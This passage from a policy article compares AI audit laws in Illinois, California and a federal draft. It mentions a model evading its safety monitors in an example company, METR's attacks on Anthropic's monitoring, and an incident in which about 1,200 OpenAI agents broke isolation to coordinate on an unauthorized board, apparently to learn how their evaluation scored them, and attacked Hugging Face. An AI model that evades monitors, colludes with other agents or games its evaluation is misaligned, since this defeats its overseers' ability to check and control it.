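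### What Illinois requires

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law generally follows those of California and New York but differs in requiring an audit. It applies to the same large frontier developers as California's law, with the same thresholds for revenue and computing power. A company must have its first audit in 2028. For a company that becomes a large frontier developer later, the requirement starts 90 days after it becomes one.

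Lawmakers changed the bill after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns. The X Radio reported that the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of audits, added protections for proprietary information, and moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

The table compares the vetoed California clause with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called.

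| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the results |
| Financial ties | Not addressed in the audit clause | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| What the auditor may see | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
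| Who receives the report | The public gets a redacted copy; the Attorney General can see the full one | The public, the Attorney General and the emergency agency get redacted copies |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered |
| Penalties for auditors | Yes | None |

An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same exception as in California for reasonable statements made in good faith. So the auditor has to confirm that the company sent its summaries and also consider whether they were misleading. The auditor can hardly judge that without the test results behind them.

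Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. That seems right, but the Act doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, so an auditor has no legal basis for failing a company whose processes work as intended but are too weak.

It's also unclear whether the auditor may run the model. The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit and mentions unredacted documents as an example. An auditor could argue that nobody can judge a claim about a model's behavior without testing the model. The company could reply that "materials" means records, and that the auditor only has to decide whether the company's statements were reasonable when it made them.

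The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, outside the audit's scope. The auditor would examine incident reporting only indirectly, through the framework's commitments on identifying and responding to incidents.

Officials also receive less than they would have under SB 1047. Within 30 days of getting the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a high-level summary and send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask for the report, the company may again redact it. No provision entitles officials to the unredacted report, although another part of the Act exempts any "unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently thought officials might sometimes hold one.

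Suppose Illinois law applies to the example company, which hires an auditor in 2028. The auditor asks for the evidence behind the claim of "no material risk". If the company has kept its monitoring tests, the auditor learns that the model evaded the monitors, but the Act, like California's law, doesn't require the company to keep raw test results. If the auditor thinks the company had no reasonable basis for its claim, the audit report should list the claim as a material deviation from the Act.

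The company might then redact the details, arguing that they would help someone attack its monitors. That could be a good reason to keep them from the public, but the Attorney General would get the same redacted copy. Because the company must normally describe and justify what it removed, the Attorney General would at least know that something was missing. A company that refused to have an audit would risk a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

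### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI, neither of which makes a frontier developer hire them.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the companies they assess may pay them at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. These organizations must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to send it their findings about any company. The bill also states that it doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary.

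A company might still want one of these audits in case someone sues over harm from its model. A court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the company it audited. The digest doesn't mention giving the state a copy. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

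Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. This does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to be lenient with a company they hope to work for afterwards.

These laws could still help Illinois, where companies will need auditors starting the month California's criteria are due. A California designation would be one way to identify competent auditors.

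### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of a federal AI law. Under the draft, private organizations certified by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would audit the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

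Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), these auditors would check compliance and also assess whether a company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The draft treats them as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Its definition of an audit isn't limited to released models. The federal center would analyze the auditors' reports.

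An auditor with this mandate could fail a company that had fully followed a weak framework, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. But the standard is hard to apply. Engineers can measure how often a model gets past its monitors, but weighing faster medical research against a small chance of many deaths is as much a political judgment as a technical one, so two competent auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

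The draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, and labor unions and consumer advocates strongly opposed it. Its sponsors then split it into separate bills. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill includes independent audits, with requirements that vary by developer size.

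In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party audits. The bill's effect on state laws is a harder question, because it would "federalize" those of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. If Congress weakened the federal audit during negotiations but kept that provision, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

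The Trump administration has instead relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that let its auditor read only a few policy documents would face no legal penalty under the accord.

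### Outside reviews so far

Without a law that requires audits, the closest equivalents have been reviews that developers agreed to. Their findings depend heavily on access. In the work on Anthropic described earlier, for example, METR learned far more from internal data and from attacking Anthropic's monitoring than from reading a risk report.

METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. No one could have learned this just by reading OpenAI's policies on isolating agents.

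The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR worked with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Investigators can hardly read 70,000 messages without a model's help, but a related model might miss the same things that OpenAI's own tools missed. A developer that supplies an investigator's main tool can also end the investigation by withdrawing that tool.

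None of these reviews was the kind of audit that Illinois will require. The developers decided whether to cooperate and, in Anthropic's case, what METR could publish. Nobody appears to have published an outside review of an internal-use summary that a developer sent to a state. Those summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't review them without the developer's help.

### Arguments over compulsory audits

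Business groups argue that it's too early to rely on AI auditors because there are no agreed standards to audit against. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that AB 1405 was "premature" for this reason and that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses already depend on.

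The comparison with financial auditing is only partly convincing. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but nobody has comparable rules for how often a model may evade its monitors before the risk is material. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which so far include little about frontier models.

Still, much useful auditing takes only ordinary skills and access to the records, such as checking whether a company ran a promised test or left a bad result out of its report. Standards matter much more when the auditor has to design new tests of the model and interpret the results. The objection is therefore a good reason to start with records, but not to postpone audits altogether. SB 813 also requires the state to convene working groups on standards, and auditors who had worked on real cases would have more to tell them.

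Another objection is that too few people are qualified to do audits. The EU's code of practice already excuses a company that searched for an outside evaluator and found none. Illinois has no such exception and requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. But few companies need an audit. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded the federal reporting thresholds, and not all of those would have had $500 million in revenue. The shortage would be more serious if auditors spent as much time on every question as METR spent on one.

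Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets, partly because details about monitoring could help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for access that is secure as well as deep. Illinois lets companies require auditors to work on site, sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on taking notes or copying documents. These rules should protect most secrets, but a company that applied them strictly could weaken the audit. If an auditor couldn't take notes and the company later disputed a finding, the auditor would have little evidence to support it.

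Cost is a weaker argument against auditing companies this large. The credits for METR's investigation came to less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. The auditors' time and the hours that the company's engineers spent answering questions would cost more, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford this, and smaller developers are exempt.

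The most serious worry is that a favorable audit could make people trust a company more than they should. In Illinois the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, and a journalist or customer could easily read that as meaning the model is safe. The company also chooses its auditor, and although it can't pay more for a good result, auditors know it can hire someone else next year. Lawmakers could deal with this by letting the state assign auditors, or by penalizing dishonest ones, as SB 1047 would have done.

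Illinois relies on disclosure instead. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, list any conflicts of interest, and describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed. Readers can therefore find out whether the auditor ran the model or only read about it, unless the company redacts that part.
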